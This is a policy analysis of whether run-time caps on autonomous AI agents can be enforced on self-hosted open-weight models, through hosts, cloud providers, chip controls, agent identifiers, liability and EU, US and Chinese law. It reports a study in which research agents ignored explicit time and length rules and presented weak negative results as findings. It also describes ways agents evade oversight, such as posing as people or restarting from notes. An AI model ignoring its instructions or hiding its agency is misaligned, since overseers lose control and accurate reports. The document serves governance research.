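Developers of open-weight models advertise that their models can work for long periods. Z.ai called its announcement of GLM-5.2 "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks". Moonshot demonstrated Kimi K3 designing a working computer chip in an autonomous run of several hours, using open-source design tools, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. These are the companies' own claims. Readers also can't tell from a successful demonstration how many attempts failed before it.

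Kimi K3 may do less well in ordinary use than in its developer's examples. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi, a commentator who reviews new models, expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. He noted that Moonshot, the developer, had scored it at maximum effort, usually with many more tokens than the closed models used. He estimated that it was at least four months, and probably six, behind the best closed models.

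An agent can run for days even if it can't complete any single task that would take a person a day. METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An open-weight model with a one-hour horizon could work through a queue of small software bugs for a month, and a run-time cap would apply to it as much as to the best closed model. For that kind of work, the gap between open and closed models hardly matters. Operators of open models can already exceed a cap if they have enough short jobs.

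Long tasks whose parts must fit together are much harder, even for closed models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, their own computer and access to the web. Each had to produce a paper fit for a leading AI conference, which the original authors reviewed as they would a submission.

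The agents did all the engineering without human help. Both papers still got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-made datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

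More time would probably not have helped, because both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be. An operator who relies on an agent to follow a time limit in its instructions over several days should expect the same problem.

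These results are tentative because they cover only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and asked other experts to judge the work, but could not release one of the papers because the original study was still private.

### Does a scaffold from outside the labs cost much?

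Someone who runs an open-weight model also needs a scaffold, and the leading labs build theirs to suit their own models. If those scaffolds accounted for much of how long an agent can work, operators who stopped using them would fall further behind than the lag between open and closed models suggests.

Kirgis and colleagues ran their main experiments in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, because it works with models from different companies. They used Claude Opus 4.8 because it had done best in trial runs. To check whether OpenClaw was limiting the agent's performance, they repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold, under the same time and budget limits. The results were similar, and nearly all the earlier failures appeared again.

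This is decent evidence that a free scaffold can keep an agent working for days, and that a lab's own scaffold would not have made the project succeed. It is only a rough measure of how much the choice of scaffold matters, because Kirgis and colleagues changed the model and the scaffold together, so a better scaffold could have made up for a worse model, or the reverse. Both set-ups also failed, so the result doesn't show which came closer to success. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's scaffold swap points the same way, although it measured only how well agents kept to a requested time.

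In the strict sense, a self-hosted agent combines an open-source scaffold with an open-weight model, and neither experiment ran one for several days. CAISI came closest by running DeepSeek V4 Pro in a simple agent loop from a public testing package. It gave the different models comparable scaffolds and token budgets. Its budget for PortBench was a million tokens, a hundredth of what AISI allowed for one attempt at "The Last Ones", so the test provides little evidence about runs of several days.

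### Good enough for what?

Many operators don't need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. By contrast, they say, DeepSeek's R1 drew a lot of attention in January 2025, but nobody used it for economically valuable work. If they are right, a company that found a provider's cap inconvenient in late 2026 could have used an open model for much of its ordinary programming, even if it had to check the results more often.

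An operator can also make up for an unreliable agent by running it repeatedly. If Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" reflects a true rate of 10%, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy 71 DeepSeek runs, although DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far per run than any of the others.

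Running an agent repeatedly works only where success is easy to recognise and failure does no harm. An attacker knows when an attempt has gained control of a machine. However, a real company's security staff might notice the failed attempts, and AISI's simulated networks have no such staff. An accountant who asked for ten versions of the same accounts would have to check all ten. The open models' unreliability is therefore a bigger handicap for most legitimate businesses than for some criminals.

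## Could cloud companies, model hosts or online services enforce a cap instead?

An operator who downloads a model to avoid a provider's limits still needs a machine that can run it and, depending on the model's size, may have to rent one from a cloud company. Operators who can't or won't run the model themselves can pay a model host to run it for them. Either way, the agent will probably also use other companies' websites and services. Any of these companies could refuse to serve an agent that has worked too long without a person, if it could tell.

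### What it takes to run a large model

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. There are eight bits in a byte, so

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Several developers now publish their largest models at roughly four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so the model's weights should take about 1,400 GB. That is more than the 1,128 GB of memory in a server with eight H200s, NVIDIA data-centre chips with 141 GB each. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro and 284 billion for V4 Flash. The table also includes a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 31B.

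| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight H200 chips each, or one with eight newer B300 chips |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | One server with eight H200 chips |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | A workstation with two large graphics cards |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | One 24 GB graphics card, or a Mac with 32 GB |

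The real files are a little larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded Kimi K3 and measured 1,561 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. DeepSeek stores most of its models' parameters in four bits and much of the rest in eight. The finished version of V4 Pro, released in August 2026, has 1.7 trillion parameters according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. It would still fit on one H200 server. The server also needs memory for the text of every conversation in progress, which can be a lot for a long-running agent.

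Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek models are "mixture of experts" networks, which are divided into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part, so even one slow agent needs the whole machine.

Instructions for running Kimi K3 differ widely on how much hardware to use. The official ones for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, set the minimum at one server with eight B300 chips, according to Hyperstack. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, a set of recipes for its own serving software, calls for 32 H200s or 16 of either of two newer chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version compressed enough to fit on a single H200 server. By the formula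 above, it would need about 875 GB. Compression on that scale usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so an operator who uses it to run on a cheaper machine gets a weaker agent.

When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, Hyperstack ran it for $64 an hour, which comes to $512 for an eight-hour night, $1,536 a day and about $46,000 for 30 days. That was a "spot" price for spare capacity, which the rental company can take back at short notice. A guaranteed machine would normally cost more. An operator with only one agent would pay for a lot of unused capacity, but if the machine could serve 50 agents at once, each would cost about $31 a day.

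Model hosts and API providers spread that cost across all their customers, which helps explain AISI's estimate of $1.19 for a long run with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For one agent or a few, paying a provider for the model's output is far cheaper than renting a machine. Most operators of the biggest open models will therefore use these services unless they have a strong reason not to.

That changes quickly as the models get smaller. *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8* describes a 143 GB version of V4 Flash that runs on a pair of H200s, two of NVIDIA's small DGX Spark desktop computers, or two RTX PRO 6000 cards, which fit in a workstation. Someone who owns either of the last two has no rental contract that a cloud company could end.

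Some useful agents need even less hardware. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 data-cleaning tasks from a long-running British survey of young people. Working in a closed environment, each agent had to read descriptions of the raw data, then write, run and correct a program to clean it. The researchers compared the results with a dataset prepared by experienced staff. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 75% of the tasks and on average got 87.9% of the variables in a task right. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 87.6%. Both can run on a single 24 GB graphics card or a Mac with 32 GB of memory.

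These were short jobs with detailed instructions, so they are weak evidence about overnight runs, though an agent that can do this work once can repeat it for a queue of datasets. The smallest model failed every task because it could not reliably format its replies for the scaffold. The researchers also had a lawful reason to run the agents locally, because rules for sensitive survey and health data often forbid sending records to an outside service.

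### Model hosts

A model host receives the same requests as any other provider, and with Kimi K3 these should be unusually complete. Moonshot trained the model to rely on its own earlier reasoning, so the customer's software has to send back each of the model's previous messages in full, including the reasoning and the tool calls. NVIDIA (2026), which offers Kimi K3 on its own servers as a trial service, also tells customers to do this. A host can therefore read what the agent did and, to the extent the reasoning is faithful, why it did it.

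This also helps a host link requests, until the conversation grows too long. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would fill that space with its own output in 5.8 hours, and sooner once command results were added. Scaffolds often shorten the history earlier. Moonshot did so at 300,000 tokens in one of its own tests, which the same agent would reach in an hour and 40 minutes. A host could therefore follow only the first part of an overnight job, unless the scaffold sends a session label.

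Whether hosts keep enough records to enforce a cap depends partly on commercial pressures. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that companies serving language models were increasingly competing for business customers with promises of confidentiality. Some offered an API that logged neither inputs nor outputs, some let customers delete logs after a set time, and some would switch off safety filters and abuse classifiers. Others promised to keep a customer's data in the customer's own part of the cloud. The no-logging terms generally still allowed real-time checks for abuse, but enforcing a time limit also requires a record of when the run began.

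Hosts of open-weight models have more reason than most to make promises like these, because hosts that serve the same weights can compete only on price, speed, reliability and terms. A host that stopped agents after two hours would give its customers a reason to move to a competitor, which could offer the identical model the same day. A customer who dislikes the rules of a closed model's provider has to accept a different model, or at least find another authorised seller.

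A cap on DeepSeek's API would affect only that API's customers, as do its decisions about which models to offer there. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) retired V4 Flash from its API and announced that it would send all requests for V4 Pro to a newer model, V4.1 Flash. API customers had no say in this, but anyone who had downloaded V4 Pro could keep running it, and so could any other host, because DeepSeek had published it under the permissive MIT licence.

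DeepSeek has also limited length directly, capping free individual users' conversation length and daily use from 16 November 2026, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. It was short of chips and wanted to concentrate its computing power on paying API customers. A company that runs a chat service can therefore impose such a limit when it wants to. But DeepSeek's caps did not apply to API customers, who are the most likely to be running agents.

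Some of this traffic goes through intermediaries, which might be better placed than any single host to enforce a cap. OpenRouter, for example, passes its customers' requests to many companies' models. OhmyNews reports that in one week of November OpenRouter handled 59.2 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone, four times as many as two months earlier. That would be enough for 592,000 of the 100-million-token runs that AISI allowed in its long cyber tests, although most of the traffic surely consists of much smaller jobs. Chinese models together accounted for 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

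An intermediary sees an account's requests even when the customer switches hosts, so it could apply one rule across all of them. It would still need to sort the requests into runs, and customers could avoid the rule by buying directly from a host. But it seems to be a better place to measure how long open-weight agents work than anything the models' developers have.

Some developers keep a little influence over large hosts through their licences. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Ordinary users can run it freely, but very large operators have to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), which cites one source putting the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue. The requirement presumably has a commercial purpose, but Moonshot could use such an agreement to make a host log sessions or put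 a time limit on any agent the host itself runs. This would cover the largest hosts, which probably carry most of the traffic, but not small hosts or private operators. DeepSeek has no similar influence because its MIT licence doesn't require large operators to make a separate agreement.

### Compute providers

When an operator rents a machine and runs the model on it, no model host is involved. Chan and colleagues call this a decentralised deployment. The term also covers agents that a user assembles from several companies' systems, where no single system is significant enough for its seller to watch closely. They warn that a malicious user could choose such a deployment to avoid detection.

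Compute providers could help with the largest cases. Someone who runs a vast number of agents can have a vast effect, and will also use enough computing power for the provider to notice. Large operators are likely to rent, because big data centres have economies of scale and businesses run their software on rented computers by default. If a provider found a large deployment and could tell that it was running agents, it could ask the customer to prove that measures such as agent identifiers or logs were in place.

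To enforce a time limit, a cloud provider would need to know how long each agent has been running. It does know which account rented the machine, for how long, and roughly how hard the chips are working, from the power they draw. Suppose a customer rents the $64-an-hour machine for a day and keeps it busy with 50 conversations at once. Those could be 50 agents that each work for 24 hours, or 2,400 agents that each work for half an hour. A two-hour cap would stop every agent in the first case and none in the second. But the bill would be $1,536 in both cases, and the power use would be much the same because the chips are doing the same kind of calculation.

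The size of a deployment is also a poor guide to how long its agents run. An inspector who started with the largest deployments would reach a bank with thousands of ten-minute jobs long before reaching one person whose agent had run for a month on two rented graphics cards. Starting with the largest is reasonable if the worry is the number of agents, as it was for Chan and colleagues, but it is a poor way to find agents that exceed an autonomy cap.

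The provider could end every rental of AI chips after, say, two hours. That would interrupt hospitals, film studios and anyone training a model, and it still wouldn't make a person look at the agent's work. The scaffold and its notes may be on another computer, so the agent could continue once a new machine was ready. Customers who rent at spot prices already have to set up their work to resume after sudden interruptions.

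To time individual runs, a compute provider would have to look inside the rented machine, at the messages passing between the scaffold and the model. It would then see about as much as a model host does. Chan and colleagues set out the objections to this kind of monitoring:

- A provider that watches what its customers run can infer sensitive things about them.
- A handful of companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.
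- Governments or the providers themselves could abuse the information.
- If a provider's security is lax, attackers could steal it.

If a compute provider inspected the machines it rents out, a hospital that runs its own model to keep patients' records private would be exposing those records to the provider. The provider would therefore lose some lawful customers to competitors or to hardware of their own, and the least trustworthy customers would probably be among the first to leave.

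Identity checks avoid most of these problems, and Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal for compute providers to carry them out. Investigators could use the checks to trace damage done from a rented machine. Like a model provider's checks, they would show who was responsible for an account but not how long its agents ran.

### Controls in the chip

Companies that rent out chips cannot enforce a rule on chips that people own. Some researchers therefore want to build controls into the chips themselves. For example, a chip could stop working unless it periodically received permission, or it could report how much computation it had done.

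Such a control would be hard to turn into an autonomy cap. The chip performs calculations on numbers, and has no more information than the rental company about which of them belong to the same run or whether a person has recently checked the agent's work. If a chip required renewed permission every two hours, the cap would apply to the machine rather than to each agent. Every agent and any other work on the chip would stop together, however long each had been running. The permission might also come from another program rather than a person.

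Chip controls could do more to restrict who runs a powerful model, or on how many chips. Even that seems some way off. Concordia AI and Z.AI noted that nobody has shown such controls working at that scale.

It is also becoming harder for one country's rules to cover the supply of chips. CafeF reports Huawei's claim that its Ascend chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro from the first day. In June 2026 the Chinese company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, according to People's Daily. Controls built only into American-designed chips would not affect models running on Chinese ones. The agents that Nixon and colleagues tested run on gaming cards and Macs. Millions of people already own such machines, and controls designed into new chips will not change the chips inside them.

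### Online services

A self-hosted agent that books flights, moves money or posts messages must use someone else's service to do it. The service's operator sees only part of the agent's activity, but that part includes the actions most likely to affect other people. Osogami suggested counting only actions with a tangible effect outside the agent, and many of those pass through an online service. The operator can also refuse them, wherever the model is running.

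Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which services could use as a basis for the refusal. An agent identifier is a mark that shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, in some versions, which agent. In an API request, it could be a header, a short line of information sent with the request. In a picture or a recording, it would have to be a watermark, which people can often remove. The designers have to decide which actions need the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved.

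Suppose a regulator gets complaints about an agent that runs a financial scam. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the agent's record, find out who operates it, and ask for an investigation or a shutdown. A bank could also refuse transactions from agents that have no identifier from a deployer it trusts, or whose identifier doesn't confirm that the user permitted the payment.

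The bank could enforce a time limit if the identifier also stated when the run began and when a person last stepped in. It could then turn away any agent that had gone eight hours without a person stepping in. A company that runs agents for its customers can record these times, but the bank would have to trust a self-hosting operator to report its own.

Chan and colleagues propose independent bodies that certify identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates so that browsers can connect to them securely. Its automatic process did much to spread secure connections. A similar body for agents would let people who run their own models get a valid identifier without going through a big company. The certificate would show that the identifier was genuine, but not that the operator's clock could be trusted, because the certifier can't observe the run any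 better than the bank can.

Software attestation, in which a machine gives cryptographic proof of which program it is running, would come closer. Chan and colleagues mention it as a way to establish where an agent comes from, but a bank could in principle also use it to accept only scaffolds known to contain a timer. The operator would have to run one of those scaffolds unmodified, on hardware that can produce the proof. An operator who wants to do business with the bank might well agree, and this is one of the few arrangements in which an outsider could have some confidence in a timer on someone else's computer. The operator could still start a second agent from the first one's notes, so the timer would limit how long each agent runs but not the total time spent on a job.

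A service can also use a cruder method that needs no information about the agent, which is to make its own permission expire. A bank could let an agent into an account for two hours and then require the account holder to confirm before it does anything more, much as banking websites log out inactive customers. The bank starts the clock itself, so it doesn't matter what the operator reports, who made the model or whose chips it runs on. The limit applies only to the agent's access to that bank, so the agent can carry on with everything else.

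### Agents that pass as people

Both methods fail if the agent can pretend to be its user. An agent can use a website through the same pages as a person, and then the service never receives an identifier or knows that it should ask for one. Chan and colleagues treat this as a serious limitation. Services could try to detect disguised agents with tests like CAPTCHA puzzles, but the tests would have to keep working as agents improve. That seems unlikely, since agents in late 2026 are much better at using ordinary software than they were when Chan and colleagues wrote.

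A service could require proof of a human identity for risky actions, as banks do when they open accounts, but agents might use forged or stolen documents. Chan and colleagues also leave open how people could prove they are human without revealing who they are.

Even confirmation from a real person might not be much of a safeguard. Anthropic found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without manual approval. A customer who is asked every two hours whether the agent may continue could easily fall into the habit of tapping "yes". An autonomy cap in a vendor's product has the same weakness, but there the person can at least see the agent's work, while the bank can show only the payments.

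An API gives an agent a standard format, predictable replies and sometimes functions made for agents, while a website meant for people is slower to use and may change without notice. Chan and colleagues expect many operators to accept conditions in return for this convenience. That is plausible for businesses, which would also lose their contracts with the services if they were caught breaking the conditions. Operators who disguise their agents will tend to be those with something to hide, so services and regulators would learn much more from identifiers about ordinary agents than about dangerous ones.

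An agent that breaks into a computer system doesn't ask for permission, so rules about identifiers can't stop the break-in. The victim can only defend itself as it would against a human intruder. Identifiers could matter before or after the break-in, for example if a bank refused to move the stolen money for an agent without a valid identifier.

Some long runs involve no outside service. The agent that modernises an old program overnight may need only the files on the operator's computer, and Nixon and colleagues' agents worked in an isolated environment. Most people would probably consider those runs harmless. Osogami's cap would still apply to some of them, depending on how the operator defined an action, but no outsider could enforce it.

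### The price of making services the gatekeepers

If banks, shops and government websites accepted only agents with approved identifiers, people would be under strong pressure to use approved companies' agents. Chan and colleagues worry that those companies could then log far more than they needed, because a government demanded it or because they had gained influence over the rules. Their agents might not suit everyone, and the paper's example is a user who needs an agent that works in a language few companies support. If most people depended on a few suppliers, a fault in one supplier's agents would also affect more people.

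This would reduce the independence that draws some people to open-weight models. Self-hosting would remain legal and possible, but a self-hosted agent would lose access to much of what makes an agent useful. The rule would exclude a small company that had never let an agent run for more than ten minutes, along with the operators it was meant for.

Chan and colleagues offer several ways to soften this. Standards could start as voluntary, so people could learn where identifiers help before the standards became law. Free, open-source tools could let self-hosters take part. Identifiers could be mandatory only on a few risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Businesses above a certain size could face stricter rules than private individuals. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting identifiers immediately, and they call for more research on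 how well these measures work and what harm they do.

The narrow version also seems much the best of these options for time limits. A laboratory that makes genetic material to order could require a named person to confirm each order, however long the agent had been working. A human would then oversee the step that matters, and the laboratory would not need to know the agent's run time.

Little of this infrastructure exists yet. Claude Code and other programming agents send session labels only to whoever runs the model, so a shop or bank never sees them. The register in Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would be closer to what Chan and colleagues describe, but it would identify the agent without limiting its run time.

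### Who could keep the time

Among companies the operator doesn't control, only one that runs the agent's loop can apply an autonomy cap as Osogami or the banks would understand it. A model host can do this if it sells hosted agents as well as model responses. If it sells only responses, it can time only the runs that the customer has labelled. In either case, the customer can move the agent to another host of the same model.

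An online service can enforce a time limit on an agent's access to it. If an agent manages money, a two-hour limit at the bank might achieve most of the purpose of a two-hour cap on the agent itself, since the agent couldn't pay anyone after that without its owner's involvement. Such a limit would do almost nothing to restrict an agent that writes software or looks for security flaws.

Compute providers can decide whom to rent to and switch machines off. That makes them useful after an incident, when investigators know which machine to look for, and perhaps before one, if a customer wants to run thousands of agents at once. But they can't tell a long run from a series of short ones unless they read their customers' data, and customers can run smaller models without them.

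## Can the law bind people who run their own agents?

A government can set a time limit for everyone in its territory, including operators who buy nothing from a model provider, cloud company or online service. The rule could be as simple as banning agents from working more than eight hours without a human check. Apart from people who would comply anyway, it would affect only operators who thought they might be caught. The chance of being caught depends on whether the operator is a company that develops models, a company that uses agents in its business, or a private individual.

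### Who would find out

Model developers are the easiest to supervise because there are few of them, and a regulator can start with their employees, published reports and incident records. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026 while investigating incidents involving the company and its models. An official with subpoena power could also find out how long OpenAI's own agents had run. But a cap on developers would cover only the agents they run or host.

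Companies that use agents leave evidence of long runs even if they don't intend to. Their staff know which jobs run overnight, their systems keep logs, and a customer who suffers a loss can obtain internal records through a lawsuit. EU rules for lorry drivers show how well a time limit can work under good conditions. Drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, a recorder in the cab logs it, and police can stop the lorry and read the recorder. A government could require a similar recorder in the scaffolds that businesses use. However, a lorry has to use public roads, while an agent can run on a machine that no inspector knows about. Inspections would work best at banks, hospitals and other organisations that already have to admit supervisors.

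If a private individual broke a limit on how long an agent may run, the authorities would usually find out only after something else had gone wrong. For example, the agent might damage someone's system, and investigators might then seize the computer and find the logs, if there were any. Governments don't inspect home computers to see how long a program has been running, and doing so would intrude on millions of people to catch a few.

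### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets no limit on how long an AI system may work by itself. Its duties on deployers (those who use an AI system under their own authority) also don't apply to individuals who use one for purely personal purposes, so most home users are exempt from them. Someone who leaves a downloaded model working on a hobby project for a month breaches none of those duties.

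The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless their use is high-risk or prohibited, or requires disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Developers of open general-purpose models can also skip some of the technical documentation required of other developers. They lose this exemption if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The documentation exemption also requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, so a developer that wrote a run-time limit into its licence might lose the exemption.

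A company that self-hosts an agent still has duties under the Act if it uses the agent for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. It must put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and follow the supplier's instructions for use. A company that builds such an agent for its own use also takes on the supplier's duties, which include designing it so that a person can interrupt it. But the Act doesn't specify how often a person must check on the agent.

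The duty to follow instructions could still produce a binding cap. If a supplier's instructions said that a person must review a recruitment agent's work every four hours, an employer who ignored them would breach the Act and risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A rejected applicant could complain to the authorities, who could ask for the logs. But suppliers have little commercial reason to write such a strict instruction, and an employer that built its own agent would write its own instructions.

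The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. If task horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about eightfold by December 2027.

### American state laws

Laws on large AI developers, like those in California, New York and Illinois, don't bind someone who only downloads a model and runs it. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Neither law limits how long an agent may run.

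California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published plan. If OpenAI's plan promised that a person would check its internal agents every 12 hours, the state could enforce that promise. But the company chooses whether to include such a limit, as with the EU's instructions for use, and this one would cover only OpenAI's own agents.

### China's rules on agents

Three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines specifically for AI agents in May 2026. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, and self-regulation for low-risk ones. Users are to keep the final say over what their agents do. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, points out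 that the guidelines are a policy document. The guidelines also aim for 70% adoption of agents and similar systems across major industries by 2027.

In November, China's industry ministry added rules for phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. According to ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, manufacturers must test the agent before the device gets network approval, and the ministry reviews updates to agents on devices already in use. Each agent should have a unique identity code, similar to the identifiers Chan and colleagues proposed. App stores must act against agents whose developers haven't completed the compatibility tests. None of these checks would catch a person who installs an open-source scaffold on an ordinary computer and connects it to a downloaded model.

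China's draft rules on AI systems that imitate human personalities required an alert after a user had spent two consecutive hours with one, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. That threshold measured the user's time rather than how long the system ran. The final rules took effect in July 2026. According to an academic in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), they don't cover agents that do office work or research, because those agents don't offer a continuing emotional relationship.

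Twenty Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, also launched a voluntary pact on agents in November. Cui (2026) reports in *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？* that the pact calls for monitoring agents while they run and cutting them off automatically when something abnormal happens. Like OpenAI's internal monitor, such a cut-off would let an agent run indefinitely as long as it behaved normally. The published accounts of these Chinese measures mention no limit on an agent's run time.

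### Making operators pay for harm

The law can make an operator pay for the damage an agent does instead of limiting how long it runs. Nobody then has to monitor the agent, and the operator can decide how often to check it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website with an investment of $100,000. He asks whether the agent should periodically seek the user's consent and, if so, how often. Under a liability rule, a user who gets the answer wrong pays for any resulting damage.

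This works only if the victim can find the operator and the operator can pay. Suppose that leaving an agent unattended overnight adds a probability $p$ of an accident that costs $H$. If the victim has a chance $q$ of finding the operator and winning in court, and the operator owns assets worth $A$, the operator's expected payment is

$$p \times q \times \min(H, A)$$

Suppose that each night an agent runs without checks adds a one in 10,000 risk of a $10 million accident. The expected harm is $1,000 a night, so checks that prevented it would be worth making at $200 a night. A company with $50 million in assets and a 90% chance of losing in court would expect to pay $900 a night without the checks, so it would make them. A private individual with $50,000 and a 10% chance of losing would expect to pay 50 cents a night, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect them. These numbers are invented,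 but the two operators would still differ under any realistic ones.

The state could require operators to buy insurance to compensate victims, as many countries do for cars. Insurers might also charge more for agents that run unattended, which would make long runs more expensive without banning them. But police can check a car's insurance by its number plate. A self-hosted agent would need a similar identifier, and its operator could leave it off.

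Victims also have to prove what happened, and the operator of a self-hosted agent may hold the only logs. A lack of logs can also hurt the operator. The law firm's analysis on Mondaq warns that a Chinese company may lose a dispute because it can't show where an instruction came from or who authorised it. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to keep records that no regulator has asked for. Courts could also treat a cap as a standard of care. If the law or an industry code set a cap of eight hours and an operator had left an agent alone for 30, the victim could more easily show negligence, but would still have to link the missing checks to the harm.

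A victim might sue the developer instead, because it is easier to find and usually richer. New EU rules on defective products, which explicitly cover software, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion might not protect a company that publishes its weights to attract paying customers. But if an operator removed the model's safeguards, the developer could argue that the operator had created the defect.

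Kolt doubts that the usual tools for controlling people who act on others' behalf, including incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He still includes liability among the principles that new legal and technical systems should support. Liability suits harms that money can repair, such as a deleted database. But Osogami proposed a cap to prevent irreversible global catastrophes, and damages would come too late for those. Liability also depends on somebody still running the agent.

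### Should the law limit the release of weights?

Companies publish weights openly and under their own names, so a regulator would know about a breach the same day. Because nobody can recall the copies, a legal limit would have to apply before release. For example, a law could require an outside test of models above a certain ability, or a period in which the developer offers the model only through its own servers. Z.ai voluntarily released GLM-5.3 in stages, and a law could make staged release compulsory.

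A legislature could borrow Osogami's filing for long runs and require the developer to show, from sessions it had hosted and recorded, that the model behaved safely over runs of a given length. Operators can ignore any limit once the weights are public, so the evidence would have to cover the longest runs they could plausibly attempt.

The main argument for such a law is that no later measure reaches an unwilling operator as reliably. Even supporters of open models have a reason to want one. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that people with limited computing power and varying expertise can improve open models and direct them toward harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity, and warns that a serious incident would probably turn the public in both countries against open models.

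The argument against a release limit is that it takes the model away from everyone to restrain a few. A hospital that keeps patient data on its own machines and checks its agent every hour would lose the model, as would operators who never check theirs. Outside researchers could not examine the weights. Concordia AI and Z.AI also found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely.

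A limit based on ability is also a poor way to control run time. A small model well below any threshold can work through a queue of easy tasks for a month, and everyone who has already downloaded a good model can keep using it. A limit on releases would therefore do little to curb unattended use in general. It makes more sense for a model that can do something dangerous over a long run that earlier open models could not.

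### Most leading open models come from China

American and European rules that bound only American and European developers would miss much of the problem, because Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen all come from Chinese companies. If the US stopped its own developers from publishing weights, operators could download these models instead, and many already do.

The thresholds in existing laws widen the gap. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations by October 2026. That is a fifth of California's threshold, so SB 53 wouldn't cover those models even if their developers moved to California. It is twice the EU's threshold, and the EU AI Act applies to any developer, wherever based, that puts a model on the EU market. The European Commission can ask such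 a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall won't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

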